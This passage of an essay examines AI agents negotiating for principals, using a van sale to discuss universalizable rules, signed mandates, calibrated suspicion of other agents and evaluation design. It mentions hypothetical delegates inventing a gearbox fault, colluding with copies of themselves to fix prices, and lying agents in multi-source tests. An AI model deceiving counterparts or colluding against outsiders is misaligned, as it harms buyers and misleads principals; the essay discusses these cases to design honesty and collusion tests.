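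The question gives the right answer about the gearbox lie, which stops working once every seller tells it. It is less helpful about an honest offer of $10,000. If every seller asked for the price that was best for them, a third of the vans in the example would go to dealers even though a buyer valued them more. Applied strictly, the question would push Karim's delegate all the way to $9,000. It can also give the wrong answer about a cartel if the delegate only imagines every seller joining, since the sellers want that to happen.

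The customers have to count as well. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, favour having AI systems base their decisions on agreements that the affected people would endorse. Customers would be unlikely to endorse a price floor, but they might well accept a rule that lets sellers bargain hard but not lie, because customers sell things too.

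Asking a model to consider what would happen if everyone followed its rule doesn't reliably make it more cooperative. When Pires and colleagues tried this, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B moved towards image score, but Gemini 1.5 Pro moved towards shunning, and Llama 3.1 8B rated everyone as bad. Telling models to maximize cooperation more consistently moved them towards image score. Newer models may reason better, but Centre for Human Progress cites tests by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed up to 22% of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order.

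### Norms and signed mandates

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was also asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. According to Colliander's account of the report, Anthropic had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was considering how often an agent should check in with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The details come from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

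A signed mandate could settle much of what Karim's instruction left open. It might state that $10,500 is a target, not a minimum, that the delegate may give up $300 to keep good relations, and that it must ask before going below $9,500. The mandate would also help assign blame if the delegate invented a gearbox, because it would show whether Karim had told the delegate there was one.

But a mandate is still an incomplete contract, and many people will sign one without reading it. It could also make bargaining tougher. A seller could show the buyer a signed order not to go below $10,500, which would be a more credible commitment than a private prompt. If both sides did this with incompatible limits, they would lose deals that both wanted.

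Setting the right level of suspicion is partly a technical problem. Anthropic had agents make decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another test, four agents each had some facts that the others lacked, and they could find the better option only by sharing those facts and taking them seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups of other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. Making an agent more suspicious of everyone might protect it from the liar but would make it harder for the agent to learn from an honest one with unexpected news.

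### What a test should measure

According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need something like the licensing exams that human brokers and advisers take, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. No single score would be enough. In the van example, three very different offers have the same joint surplus of $1,333, even though one depends on a lie, and ranking delegates by the principal's payoff would place the delegate that lied at the top.

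To test instruction fidelity, researchers should ask principals what they want before the negotiation, then show them what the delegate knew and did and ask which moves they would have changed. They should distinguish misunderstanding from poor bargaining, as Anthropic did by having people rank the books themselves. A large difference between principals' answers before and after the negotiation would be a reason for the delegate to check in more often.

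Researchers should measure bargaining skill separately, for example by the share of the honestly attainable gain that the delegate gets, in both roles and against a range of opponents. To test honesty, they should create situations in which lying would help the delegate but nobody has asked it to lie, and check every factual claim it makes. They should also record the counterpart's gain and the share of the possible joint surplus that the two sides achieve.

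Tests of one delegate at a time would miss collusion, so researchers also need to test the delegate with copies of itself, other companies' models and people, in markets where outsiders can lose money. They should compare prices with the competitive level even if the delegates never exchange a message. Finally, they should let principals see their own results and switch delegates over several rounds, because a delegate that passes every other test won't do much good if principals abandon it for one that lies.
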